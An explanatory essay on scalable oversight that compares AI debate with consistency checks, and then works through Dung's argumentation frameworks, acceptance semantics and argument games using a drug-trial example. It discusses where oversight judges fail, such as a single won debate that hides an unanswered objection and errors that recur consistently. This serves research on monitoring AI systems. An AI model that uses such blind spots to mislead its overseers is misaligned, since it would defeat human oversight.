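# Does adversarial debate tell an overseer more than internal consistency does?

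## What do debate and consistency checks each ask of an AI's answer?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person or a weaker model judges, and the winner is rewarded. A consistency check is simpler: an overseer asks one system several related questions, or the same question many times, and looks at whether the answers fit together. Neither method needs an answer key. An answer passes a consistency check if it agrees with the system's other answers, but to win a debate it has to hold up against an opponent that is rewarded for discrediting it.

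### The oversight problem

Developers train language models by rewarding good outputs. The reward is easy to compute when a computer can grade the output, as with a numerical answer or a suite of software tests. Otherwise a person has to judge the output, and may not be able to do so reliably. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the computer scientist Julian Michael asked how anyone can supervise a system on a task they cannot do themselves. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that is too long or too hard for people to check directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as getting accurate feedback during training from judges with limited skill and time.

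*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of work that can't practically be checked directly. An AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and submits a paper and a codebase. It has made dozens of choices, each with several defensible options, under rules that weren't in its instructions. For example, a researcher shouldn't compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. The paper could look the same whether or not the agent followed that rule. An expert would have to retrace the whole project to find out, and then using the agent would save no work.

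### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favor whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning.

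"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first agent, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, and the judge, thinking of the weather, is inclined to agree. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion flips at almost every turn, so the game continues even when the judge feels sure. It ends when one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and concedes. Alice also loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

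That last rule keeps debates short. The full case for a vacation spot is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, which is far too large to read. A debate follows a single path down it. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on an astronomical number of possible continuations. One game between two strong players still gives some evidence about how good the move is, and a beginner can count the score at the end.

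"AI safety via debate" rests on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a lying agent is easy to beat, and the best policy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats the claim as an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others. Much of the benefit is supposed to come during training, when the judge's verdicts serve as rewards that encourage honesty. After training, a developer can use the agent's opening answer without running the debate.

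In the original debate game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, researchers instead assign each debater a side, which forces one of them to defend a false answer. This makes it easy to count how often the debater with the correct answer wins.

"Debate" is also used more loosely for methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. They have no judge and no reward for beating an opponent, so they have more in common with a consistency check.

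### Logical, statistical and probabilistic checks

A logical consistency check looks for contradictions among a model's answers. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team wins the cup without doing so. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), the source of this example, describes each check as a pair of relations, P and Q. Whenever P holds among some questions, Q must hold among the true answers. If a model's answers violate Q, the overseer can be certain that at least one is wrong without knowing any of the true answers. These checks found mistakes even in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far above human level, which sometimes gave very different odds for a position and its mirror image.

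A consistency violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Finding no violations proves very little, because false statements can be consistent with one another.

Statistical checks use repetition. If an overseer asks a model the same algebra problem eight times and gets 12 seven times and 15 once, the overseer takes the majority answer, 12. This is usually called self-consistency. The rationale, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), is that an unsure model will scatter its answers, so agreement is a sign of knowledge.

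A model can be wrong in the same way every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when fifteen random samples all mean the same as the model's default answer and that answer is false. Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide by computing the chance that two wrong replies to the same problem, drawn at random, match. With five wrong replies, four of them identical, the chance is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. When he ran the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning, reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On one set of hard science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly canceled, so voting did not become useless, but the errors that remained were more likely to agree with each other.

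A probabilistic check tests whether a model's answers to different questions predict one another. If a model has labeled 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 4 = 8 as true and 2 + 2 = 5 as false, it should be able to predict the label for 3 + 3 = 7. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, turned this idea into an algorithm, internal coherence maximization, that labels a whole dataset without human help. To score a set of labels, the algorithm hides each label in turn, computes the probability the model gives that label given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. It searches for the set with the highest score.

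The search can make every label perfectly predictable just by marking everything "true". Wen and colleagues therefore add a logical check to this probabilistic one, subtracting a penalty whenever labels break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to one question cannot both be true. The score for a set of labels D is U(D) = αP(D) − I(D), where P is the predictability score, I counts the contradictions and α sets the balance between them.

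High mutual predictability shows that the labels follow one concept that comes naturally to the model. That concept is often truth, but the score can be high when it isn't. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, a preference no model could have inferred, their algorithm did no better than chance. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) raises a worse possibility, that the labels may follow a feature more prominent to the model than truth without the overseers noticing.

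This score is closely related to coherence, the joint probability that a model assigns to all its answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that debate is itself a search for coherence. If they are right, debate and consistency checking differ much less than they seem to.

### One answer about a drug

Suppose a model's answer to a medical question, which we'll call A, is that the drug works because a trial showed improvement. A passes all three checks. Nothing in the model's other answers contradicts it, the model gives it all twenty times the question is asked, and the model's other answers about the drug, the disease and the patients are what one would predict from A.

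Now pay an opponent to attack it. The opponent's reply is B: the trial was unblinded. Patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, and their hopes could have produced the improvement. B leaves the recorded improvement alone. What it removes is the reason for crediting the drug. The first debater comes back with C: an auditor examined the blinding, and it held. If C is true, B fails and A stands again, this time with an answer to an objection that nobody had raised during the checks. (Argumentation theory has exact definitions of attack and defense for exchanges like this one.)

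A consistency check might have found B if the overseer had known why blinding matters and had thought to ask the model whether the trial was blinded. But consistency checks give no one an incentive to think of that question. The opponent in a debate has that incentive, though it also has an incentive to say "unblinded" whether or not it is true.

### Three meanings of "more information"

Whether debate tells an overseer more than consistency checks do depends on what counts as extra information. It could be a fact new to the judge, a reason for the judge to change a belief, or the result of further computation on what the model already held. People who disagree about debate sometimes mean different things by "information".

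*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest example of debate transferring facts. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. A software tool marked any quotation that matched the story word for word, and the judge was told to trust only marked quotations. The judge therefore received facts from the story in a form that the debaters could not forge. Counting matching answers gives an overseer no such facts, so in this sense debate can provide more.

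Debate's advantage depends on whether the judge can check the debaters' claims, though. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. In the drug case, C is a new fact for the judge if the judge can open the audit report. Otherwise it is one debater's word against another's. If the two debaters are copies of a single model with no outside sources, the judge may learn a great deal, but every fact in the debate was already in the model.

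It is harder to measure whether a debate gives a judge a reason to change a belief than whether it gives the judge new facts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no hidden text and no privileged access to the right answers. They asked judges to pick one of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, then showed them a debate and asked again. The change between the two replies measures the debate's effect separately from what the judge already knew. On average, human judges moved toward the truth, while most of the weaker AI judges made no comparable gain. Some of the change may still come from new facts, because a debater can recall something the judge never knew. It can also come from a debater reminding the judge of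 something the judge already knew, such as that unblinded trials mislead. The reasons a debate supplies can also talk a judge out of a correct opinion.

In classical information theory, processing a message can never increase what it carries about its source. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains why computation can still increase the information available to an observer with limited computing power. A reader with unlimited computing power could get the enemy's plans directly from an intercepted message in cipher. Anyone else can use the plans only after decrypting the message, although decryption adds no new data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also measures information by what an observer with limited computing power can learn, and finds that computation can create information.

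Most of the mathematical theory of debate is about information of this kind. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice stating how many prime numbers lie below some enormous bound, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. For a bound of a hundred digits, this takes about 330 halvings. Apart from the final test, the judge only has to do some addition and doesn't need to count the primes.

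Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, expect an AI's advantage over people to consist largely of facts about the world that people have not learned, rather than of greater computational power. Physics probably prevents any machine from solving the hardest computational problems in general. When a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve one, it has more likely learned something about the proteins that nature makes. If the AI's advantage is mostly knowledge of this kind, the judge is often like someone who hears about the audit without seeing the report, and the halving trick is little help.

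Computation is also where debate and consistency checking are hardest to tell apart, because both can work with only the information the model already has. If debate has an advantage here, it must come from what the opponent gets the model to examine. For example, an opponent trying to win might ask how the trial was run.

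## How does argumentation theory separate a consistent position from a defensible one?

Argumentation theory studies when it is reasonable to accept an argument, given the arguments against it. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the field its standard definitions. He wanted to make precise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and started with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker blames the other government for blocking negotiations, because it does not recognize his own. The second speaker answers that the first speaker's government withholds recognition too. Neither can now claim victory without weakening his own position. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government. If that is a good reason to withhold recognition, the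 second speaker's reply fails.

The second speaker lost because he had no answer to the last objection, even though he did not contradict himself. Dung's definitions make this difference between a consistent position and a defensible one exact.

### Conflict-free and admissible sets

An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. It can be drawn as points joined by arrows. The framework ignores what the arguments are about and how they are put together. The drug example has three of them. A is the argument that the drug works because a trial showed improvement, B is the objection that the trial was unblinded, and C is the reply that an auditor found the blinding intact. C attacks B, and B attacks A:

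C → B → A

A set of arguments is conflict-free, the counterpart of consistent, if no member attacks any member. The three arguments A, B and C form eight sets, and five of these are conflict-free: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. The other three each contain B and an argument it conflicts with.

A set defends an argument if some member of the set attacks each of that argument's attackers. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all of its members, and an argument is defensible if it belongs to at least one admissible set. Only three of the five conflict-free sets in the drug example are admissible:

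- The empty set passes trivially, since someone who accepts nothing has nothing to defend.
- {A} fails, because B attacks A and A does not attack B.
- {B} fails, because C attacks B and B does not attack C.
- {C} passes, because nothing attacks C.
- {A, C} passes, because the only attack on it comes from B, and C attacks B.

So A is defensible, but only together with C. Any part of a consistent position is also consistent, so removing C from {A, C} preserves consistency but leaves A without an answer to B. If a model states only A, then to judge whether A is defensible, an overseer has to find out whether a reply like C exists.

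A new objection can make a set of arguments inadmissible without creating a conflict within it. Suppose someone points out that the auditor works for the manufacturer. {A, C} is still conflict-free, because A and C still do not attack each other, but it is no longer admissible unless one of them answers the objection. One can check a set for conflicts by looking only at its members, but to check whether it is admissible, one also has to know what other people might say against it.

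Dung describes argumentation as resting on "external stability", meaning that accepted arguments hold up against the arguments outside. Most logics of tentative reasoning instead require "internal stability", which depends only on relations among the beliefs themselves. Not every internal test is weaker than an external one, since internal stability in his sense requires a set of beliefs to be able to reproduce itself as well as be free of conflict. Dung calls the two kinds of stability two sides of the same coin and shows that several leading logics of the internal kind are forms of argumentation framework, so the weak test is freedom from conflict alone.

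### Reversing one arrow

Suppose now that the opponent produces photographs of the trial's pill bottles, with the name of the drug on the label, and that the auditor turns out to have read only the trial's written plan. The evidence for B now defeats the audit, so B attacks C and C no longer attacks B:

C ← B → A

The same pairs of arguments conflict as before, so the five conflict-free sets have not changed. However, only the empty set and {B} are still admissible, because {A}, {C} and {A, C} contain nothing that attacks B. A was therefore defensible before the photographs arrived but no longer is.

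A consistency check cannot tell these two situations apart. In both, it shows that B is incompatible with A and C, but not which side to reject. That depends on the direction of each attack, which helps determine whether a set of arguments is admissible but not whether it is conflict-free.

### The work of finding a defense

With three arguments, anyone can find the admissible sets by hand, but in larger frameworks the search can be very hard. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a standard construction that turns a logic puzzle into a framework. The puzzle has yes-or-no choices, such as x and y, and conditions on them. Each choice becomes a pair of arguments, "x" and "not x", one for each answer, which attack each other. Each condition becomes an argument that attacks a final claim, F. Each answer that would satisfy a condition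 attacks that condition.

If the conditions are "x or y" and "not x or y", choosing y satisfies both, so the argument y attacks both of F's attackers and {F, y} is admissible. Adding a third condition, "not y", makes F indefensible, because without y the first condition requires x and the second requires not x. The set {F} is conflict-free in both cases because F never attacks itself.

In general, F is defensible exactly when some combination of choices meets all the conditions. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, the textbook example of a problem that seems to need a long search in the worst case. Checking a defense that someone else has found is easy, since one just follows the arrows into the set and checks that each attacker has an arrow coming back. Fichte and colleagues note that most questions about conflict-free sets are easy too. Deciding whether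 an argument is defensible can therefore take far more computation than deciding whether it is conflict-free, and a debater who supplies a defense saves the judge that work.

Checking a set of arguments for conflicts is easy only when all the attacks between them are already given. If the arguments are sentences in ordinary language or formulas in logic, someone first has to work out which of them are incompatible, and that can be as hard as the satisfiability problem.

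### When every attack is mutual

In one large class of frameworks, a consistent position is always defensible. Coste-Marquis, Devred and Marquis proved in *Systèmes d'argumentation symétriques* that when every attack is mutual and no argument attacks itself, a set of arguments is admissible (defensible) if and only if it is conflict-free (consistent).

If an argument Y outside a conflict-free set attacks one of its members, X, then X attacks Y in return, because attacks are mutual. Any conflict-free set therefore already contains the counterattacks it needs.

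Every argument in such a framework is therefore defensible, since any argument that does not attack itself forms a conflict-free set on its own. Dung uses the well-known example of Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. Each argument answers the other by attacking it, so a person could defend either one indefinitely. A more cautious person could accept only the arguments that belong to every maximal admissible set, but Coste-Marquis and colleagues show that in a symmetric framework these are just the arguments that nothing attacks. The choice is then between accepting any consistent position and accepting only what nobody disputes.

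The converse also holds. If Y attacks X, and X attacks neither Y nor itself, then {X} is conflict-free but not admissible. The whole difference between the two notions comes from one-way attacks of this kind. The table shows which of the five conflict-free sets in the drug example are admissible as the arrows change.

| Conflict-free set | C attacks B, B attacks A | B attacks C and A | B and C attack each other, B attacks A | Every attack is mutual |
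|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | admissible | admissible | admissible | admissible |
| {A} | no | no | no | admissible |
| {B} | no | admissible | admissible | admissible |
| {C} | admissible | no | admissible | admissible |
| {A, C} | admissible | no | admissible | admissible |

The last column points to a problem for AI debate. If two debaters only contradict each other, each claim answers the other, and a judge who applies this test learns only that the claims are incompatible, which was clear at the start. How much defensibility adds to consistency therefore depends on how often one claim attacks another without being attacked back. Coste-Marquis and colleagues do not consider symmetry an especially restrictive assumption, and they cite an existing formal system in which refutation is symmetric. But one-way attacks are common in the kinds of dispute that overseers care about.

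### What makes an attack one-way

One source of one-way attacks is the undercutting argument, which breaks the link between some evidence and a conclusion without denying either. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, illustrate it with the claim that an object is red because John says it looks red. The reply that Suzy says it looks blue is a rebuttal. It supports the opposite conclusion, so the two arguments attack each other. If someone replies instead that a red lamp is shining on the object, then looking red is no longer a reason to think the object is red, though the lamp is no reason to think it isn't. This attack goes only one way, because the object looking red doesn't show that the lamp is off.

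B is also an undercutting argument, because it attacks only the inference that the drug caused the improvement. A contains no claim about blinding, so it cannot attack B in return. A second trial in which the drug did no better than a placebo would rebut A.

An opponent can also attack a premise, for example by showing that a clerk swapped the results of the two groups. In the course reader *Computational Argumentation*, Prakken (2025) calls this undermining. It is the only way to attack a strictly deductive argument, because the conclusion of a valid deduction must be true if its premises are.

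B and C, by contrast, contradict each other outright, since B's claim is that the trial was unblinded and C's conclusion is that the blinding held. The attack therefore appears mutual, but a judgment about evidence made it one-way. An auditor's finding counts for more than an opponent's bare assertion, and photographs of labeled bottles count for more than an audit of the paperwork. Argumentation theorists handle this by separating attack from defeat. In Prakken's version, one argument defeats another if it attacks the other and is not the weaker of the two. One then draws arrows only for defeats and applies Dung's definitions as before. Depending on the field, arguments may be ranked by the reliability of a test or an observer, the expertise of an adviser, or the rank of a statute or a court.

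People can also argue about how arguments rank. Prakken describes a dispute over whether a newspaper may report on a politician's illness. One side argues that health is private and that the politician objects to publication. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister, that the illness might affect her work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. Both sides accept all of these premises, so the premises alone don't settle the dispute. The first side then argues that the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that privacy takes priority when the likelihood is small. This ranks the first side's original argument above the other side's without adding a new claim about publication, so the mutual attack becomes a one-way defeat. The other side could still reply that even a small likelihood is enough when the official is important.

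The table's third column shows the case where a judge cannot rank the evidence about blinding. B is then defensible, and so is A together with C, so the exchange does not settle whether the drug works. Defensibility is still a stricter test than consistency, because {A} alone is consistent but not defensible. Anyone who wants to keep A must also accept C, the claim that the blinding held, which an overseer can check.

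Rankings can mislead a judge who applies them to undercutting arguments. Suppose the judge trusts the trial's sponsor more than the opponent and therefore strikes out B's attack on A. No attack then remains between A and B. If C is also excluded, the set {A, B} becomes conflict-free and admissible, and the judge credits the drug because of a trial that the judge accepts was unblinded.

Applying the definitions correctly does not show that the accepted arguments are true. Prakken explains that argumentation theory is about whether a person is justified in accepting a claim, given the arguments available. If the auditor took a bribe and nobody has found out, {A, C} is still admissible, even though the drug may be useless.

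### Contradictions that survive the test

Dung's definitions treat arguments as points in a graph, so they account only for the conflicts drawn as arrows between them. Caminada and Amgoud found that several published systems for generating the arrows left some out, with absurd results. In their best-known example, John wears something that looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. People who wear such rings are usually married, and people who stay out late like that are usually bachelors. Both rules allow exceptions, but two further rules do not: a married man has a wife, and a bachelor has none.

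These rules produce an argument that John has a wife and an argument that he has none, and the two attack each other. The arguments that stop one step earlier, at "John is married" and "John is a bachelor", have no attackers, because neither conclusion is literally the negation of the other. They therefore form an admissible set and even belong to the grounded extension, the most cautious standard choice of which arguments to accept. A user of such a system would read that John is married and that he is a bachelor, but not whether he has a wife.

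Caminada and Amgoud proposed three conditions, called rationality postulates, that any system of this kind should satisfy:

- Closure: if the accepted conclusions imply something by exceptionless rules, the system accepts that too.
- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions never include a statement and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction appears even after one draws every exceptionless consequence of the accepted conclusions.

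The output about John satisfies direct consistency but violates the other two. Treating two arguments as conflicting whenever their conclusions lead to a contradiction fixes this case, but it fails when three or more conclusions are incompatible together and any two of them are compatible. Caminada and Amgoud give examples of this kind in which systems that can handle the John case still fail. A consistency check that compares a model's answers two at a time would also miss these conflicts.

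Their own repair has two parts. The first adds the contrapositive of every rule that has no exceptions. For example, "a married man has a wife" becomes "a man without a wife is not married". The argument that John is a bachelor can then be extended to conclude that he has no wife and is therefore not married, which attacks the argument that he is married. The argument that he is married can likewise be extended to attack the argument that he is a bachelor.

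This is enough for the grounded extension, which now contains neither claim, but not for admissible sets in general. "Married" and "bachelor" can still answer the new attacks by contradicting their conclusions, so the pair defends itself. The second part of the repair prevents this by letting an argument contradict another only at a step that allows exceptions. The step from "no wife" to "not married" allows none, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to dispute the doubtful step from staying out late to being a bachelor. With both parts of the repair, either claim can be defended alone, but the two can't be defended together.

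The repair shows how much of the work lies in drawing the arrows. A judge in an AI debate has no formal system to supply the missing ones. If neither debater notices that two accepted claims are incompatible, the judge can end up believing that John is a married bachelor. (Claims that no debater challenges are a large subject of their own.)

### Exposing a contradiction during the argument

An older way to keep contradictions out is to check every argument before accepting it. In the usual formal systems based on classical logic, an argument is a set of premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and it is legitimate only if the premises are consistent and none is superfluous. D'Agostino and Modgil, in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, object that no real reasoner has the resources to make these checks. Even in the simplest logic, there is no known fast way to test whether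 a conclusion follows, and testing for superfluous premises appears to be harder still. They also object that people do not argue this way. In practice, people find out that someone's premises are inconsistent when an opponent shows it, as Socrates did by deriving a contradiction from what the other person had already granted.

Simply removing the checks would open any belief to attack, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Someone could validly derive from "the bottles were labeled" and "the bottles were not labeled" that Paris is not in France, and use that to attack another person's unrelated belief about Paris.

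D'Agostino and Modgil solve the problem by dividing an argument's premises into two kinds. The speaker is committed to some premises and supposes others only for the sake of argument, because the opponent is committed to them. Other arguments can attack the speaker's commitments but not the suppositions, so nothing can attack an argument made up entirely of suppositions.

A debater defending the drug might say that it turned patients' tongues blue, that patients whose tongues turned blue knew which pill they were taking, and that the patients did not know which pill they were taking. The opponent can reply that, if all this is true, the patients both knew and did not know. The opponent has made no claim about the trial and so has nothing to defend. After that reply, no admissible set can contain all three statements, however reliable their source. The same kind of reply defeats the argument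 about Paris, since its premises contradict each other and anyone can point that out.

The distinction also lets a debater use an opponent's premises without adopting them. van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, in *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, give an example about academic travel. A researcher would rather attend a conference in Athens or Berlin than one in Cairo, but the budget does not cover both Athens and Berlin, and attending both would leave too little time to get to Cairo. An objector argues that the researcher will be in Athens and Berlin and so cannot go to Cairo. The researcher can reply that if they go to Athens, as the objector says, the budget rules out Berlin. The objection fails, and the argument for going to Cairo stands. In the older systems, the researcher would have had to commit to going to Athens to make this reply,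 and the objector could then have attacked that commitment.

Systems of this kind satisfy the consistency postulates without testing any argument's premises in advance. The people arguing only need to be able to put forward each premise as an argument of its own and, if they have built two arguments with opposite conclusions, to combine the premises into an argument that ends in a contradiction. In the blue tongues example, the opponent only has to derive that the patients knew, notice the conflict and combine the premises. Under the older approach, ruling out the three statements could also depend on whether the opponent could reason backward from "the patients did not know" to "their tongues did not turn blue".

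In Dung's definition, a set has to be free of conflict before the question of defense comes up. In the dialectical version, by contrast, an inconsistency among someone's commitments is one more thing an opponent can attack, alongside missing blinding and mistyped data. An opponent who looks for contradictions can therefore serve as a logical consistency check during a debate. Like the check, the attack does not show which of the three statements about the patients must be given up.

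The guarantee covers only contradictions that somebody can derive. If it took fifty steps to get from the drug's chemistry to blue tongues, and nobody in the debate could follow them, an admissible set could contain statements that contradict one another. Closure has a similar limit, since the system can accept only consequences for which someone has built an argument. D'Agostino and Modgil make this limit explicit with a method of proof that assigns each argument a depth. For any fixed depth, a computer can construct the arguments in reasonable time, and each increase in depth corresponds to a more capable reasoner. A position can therefore be defensible against an opponent who reasons at a shallow depth but not against one who reasons more deeply, even if nobody has learned a new fact about the trial.

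## What does winning a debate prove, and under which rule?

Two defensible positions can contradict each other. In the drug example, {B} and {A, C} do so when the judge cannot rank the evidence about blinding, because B and C then attack each other. To reach a verdict, the judge needs a further rule about which admissible sets to accept. Argumentation theorists call such a rule a semantics and the sets it selects extensions. Dung's 1995 paper defined the four standard semantics, and a claim that wins under one can lose under another.

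### Four rules for accepting arguments

A complete extension is an admissible set that includes every argument it defends. In the original chain, C → B → A, the set {C} is admissible, but C defends A, so someone who accepts C has no reason to hold back from A. Only {A, C} is complete. The other three rules each pick out complete extensions of a particular kind:

- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
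- A preferred extension is a complete extension that is not part of any larger one.
- A stable extension is a complete extension that attacks every argument outside it.

Caminada points out in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* that every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but may have no stable extension.

*Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Caminada, 2009) gives a simple procedure for finding the grounded extension. The procedure first marks every argument that has no attackers "in". It then marks every argument that an "in" argument attacks "out", and marks "in" any argument whose attackers are all "out", repeating these two steps until nothing changes. Any argument left unmarked is undecided. On the chain, C is in, B is out and A is in. When B and C attack each other, all three arguments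 have an attacker, so the procedure marks none of them and the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {B} and {A, C}, and both are also stable.

If there are several extensions, a judge can accept an argument credulously, if it belongs to at least one of them, or sceptically, if it belongs to all of them. In the tied drug case, a credulous judge may accept any of A, B and C, though not all together, and a sceptical judge accepts none. Every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension, so "defensible" means the same as credulously acceptable under preferred semantics.

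Credulous acceptance can be very weak. Fichte and colleagues describe a doctor who must choose quickly between starting treatment X, starting treatment Y and waiting for more data. Their framework of seven arguments has three stable extensions, one for each option. Learning that starting X is credulously acceptable tells the doctor almost nothing, because the other two options are too. They measure how much two extensions disagree by counting the arguments that belong to one but not the other. The extensions for X and Y differ by six arguments, and each differs from the extension for waiting by four.

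### Cases where the rules disagree

Suppose three inspectors visited the trial. The first says that the second's report is worthless, the second says the same of the third's, and the third says the same of the first's. Accepting the first report means rejecting the second, which removes the only objection to the third, and the third attacks the first. No admissible set contains any of the three reports, so the grounded extension and the only preferred extension are both empty. There is no stable extension, because a stable extension must attack every report outside it and the empty set attacks none. Taken literally, sceptical acceptance under stable semantics would accept all three reports, because it requires only that a report be in every stable extension, and there are no stable extensions.

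A ring of four inspectors, by contrast, has two stable positions. The first and third can stand together against the second and fourth, or the other way around. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites a general theorem that explains why a stable position exists here: a finite framework with no cycle of odd length always has a stable extension.

The rules also give different results when two incompatible arguments defend the same conclusion. Let a be the argument that a team in Oslo was the only outside group to analyze the trial data, and b the argument that a team in Lyon was. They attack each other, and both attack c, the objection that nobody but the manufacturer saw the data. c attacks d, the argument that the drug works. The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, so a sceptical judge under preferred semantics accepts d without deciding which team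 analyzed the data. The grounded extension is empty, so a judge under grounded semantics does not accept d.

The better answer depends on why the two accounts conflict. If an honest witness mixed up two cities, d is safe to accept. If each account is evidence that the other is a lie, there may have been no outside team, so the grounded answer seems better.

Stable semantics can even force a judge to accept a claim that has no better evidence than its opposite. Modgil and Caminada give an example that joins a ring of three arguments to a pair that attack each other. In terms of the inspectors, one witness says that the first inspector visited the site, and another says that the first inspector never came. The second witness's statement also attacks the first inspector's report. If the judge believes the second witness, the first inspector's report is defeated, so the second inspector's report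 stands and defeats the third. If the judge believes the first witness, the ring stays unresolved. Both positions are preferred, but only the one that breaks the ring is stable. A judge who insists on a yes or no about every argument must therefore conclude that the first inspector never came.

| Framework | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| C attacks B, B attacks A | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
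| B and C attack each other, B attacks A | empty | {B} or {A, C} | {B} or {A, C} |
| Three inspectors in a ring | empty | empty | none |
| a and b attack each other and c, c attacks d | empty | {a, d} or {b, d} | {a, d} or {b, d} |
| Ring of three with two witnesses | empty | first witness alone, or second witness with second inspector | second witness with second inspector |

Every disagreement in the table involves a cycle. In a finite framework without cycles, some argument has no attacker, so the marking procedure starts there and eventually marks every argument in or out. The framework then has only one complete extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable.

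### Two argument games

Argument games connect these definitions, which describe sets of arguments, to debates, which are sequences of moves. In the version that Modgil and Caminada present, a proponent opens with the argument to be tested, and then the two players take turns attacking each other's last argument. A player who has no legal reply loses that line of play, but may go back and try a different reply at an earlier point. The proponent has a winning strategy if there is a plan that answers every attack the opponent may legally make. The plan needs only one good answer to each attack.

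The two standard games differ in who may repeat an argument within a line of play. Only the opponent may do so in the grounded game, and only the proponent in the preferred game. In both, the proponent's own arguments must not attack each other.

Each game has a theorem specifying when the proponent has a winning strategy. In the grounded game, this is exactly when the opening argument belongs to the grounded extension. In the preferred game, it is exactly when the opening argument belongs to some admissible set, and therefore to some preferred extension.

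In the tied drug case, the proponent opens with A, the opponent replies B and the proponent replies C. In the grounded game, the proponent cannot repeat an argument, but the opponent can. The opponent plays B again, because B also attacks C. Only C attacks B, and the proponent has already used it, so the proponent loses. In the preferred game, the opponent cannot repeat B, which is the only argument that attacks C, so the proponent wins.

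If the other debater opens with B, the opponent replies C, and in the preferred game the debater who opened wins by repeating B. Each side therefore has a winning strategy for its own claim in the preferred game, but neither has one in the grounded game. A winning strategy in the preferred game proves that a claim is defensible, but not that the rival claim is indefensible.

The repetition rules also affect how much a win proves beyond consistency. When every attack is mutual, any consistent claim is defensible, so a proponent in the preferred game can win just by restating the opening claim. The grounded game does not allow this. A defense there must rest on something other than itself, and every line in a winning strategy ends at an argument that nothing attacks.

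### One won debate is not a winning strategy

Both theorems are about strategies, whereas an overseer usually sees one debate. Suppose there is a second objection to A, called D, which says that a clerk swapped the results of the two groups, and nobody can answer it. An opponent who plays B instead loses to C. The overseer sees A win, but this shows only that one objection failed. A belongs to no admissible set, and D would have beaten it.

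A lost debate can mislead in the same way, because the proponent may have picked a bad reply. Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, give an example that comes down to five arguments. Argument 1 is the claim, and 2 attacks it. Both 3 and 4 attack 2, and they also attack each other. Finally, 5 attacks 4. The proponent has three strategies:

- Answering 2 with 4 loses, because the opponent plays 5 and nothing attacks 5.
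- Answering 2 with 3, and then answering 4 with 3 again, never runs out of replies but never ends either. It wins the preferred game and loses the grounded one.
- Answering 2 with 3, and then answering 4 with 5, wins both games, because the opponent has no reply to 5.

The claim is accepted under the grounded extension, the most cautious of the four standards, but a proponent who chose the first strategy would lose.

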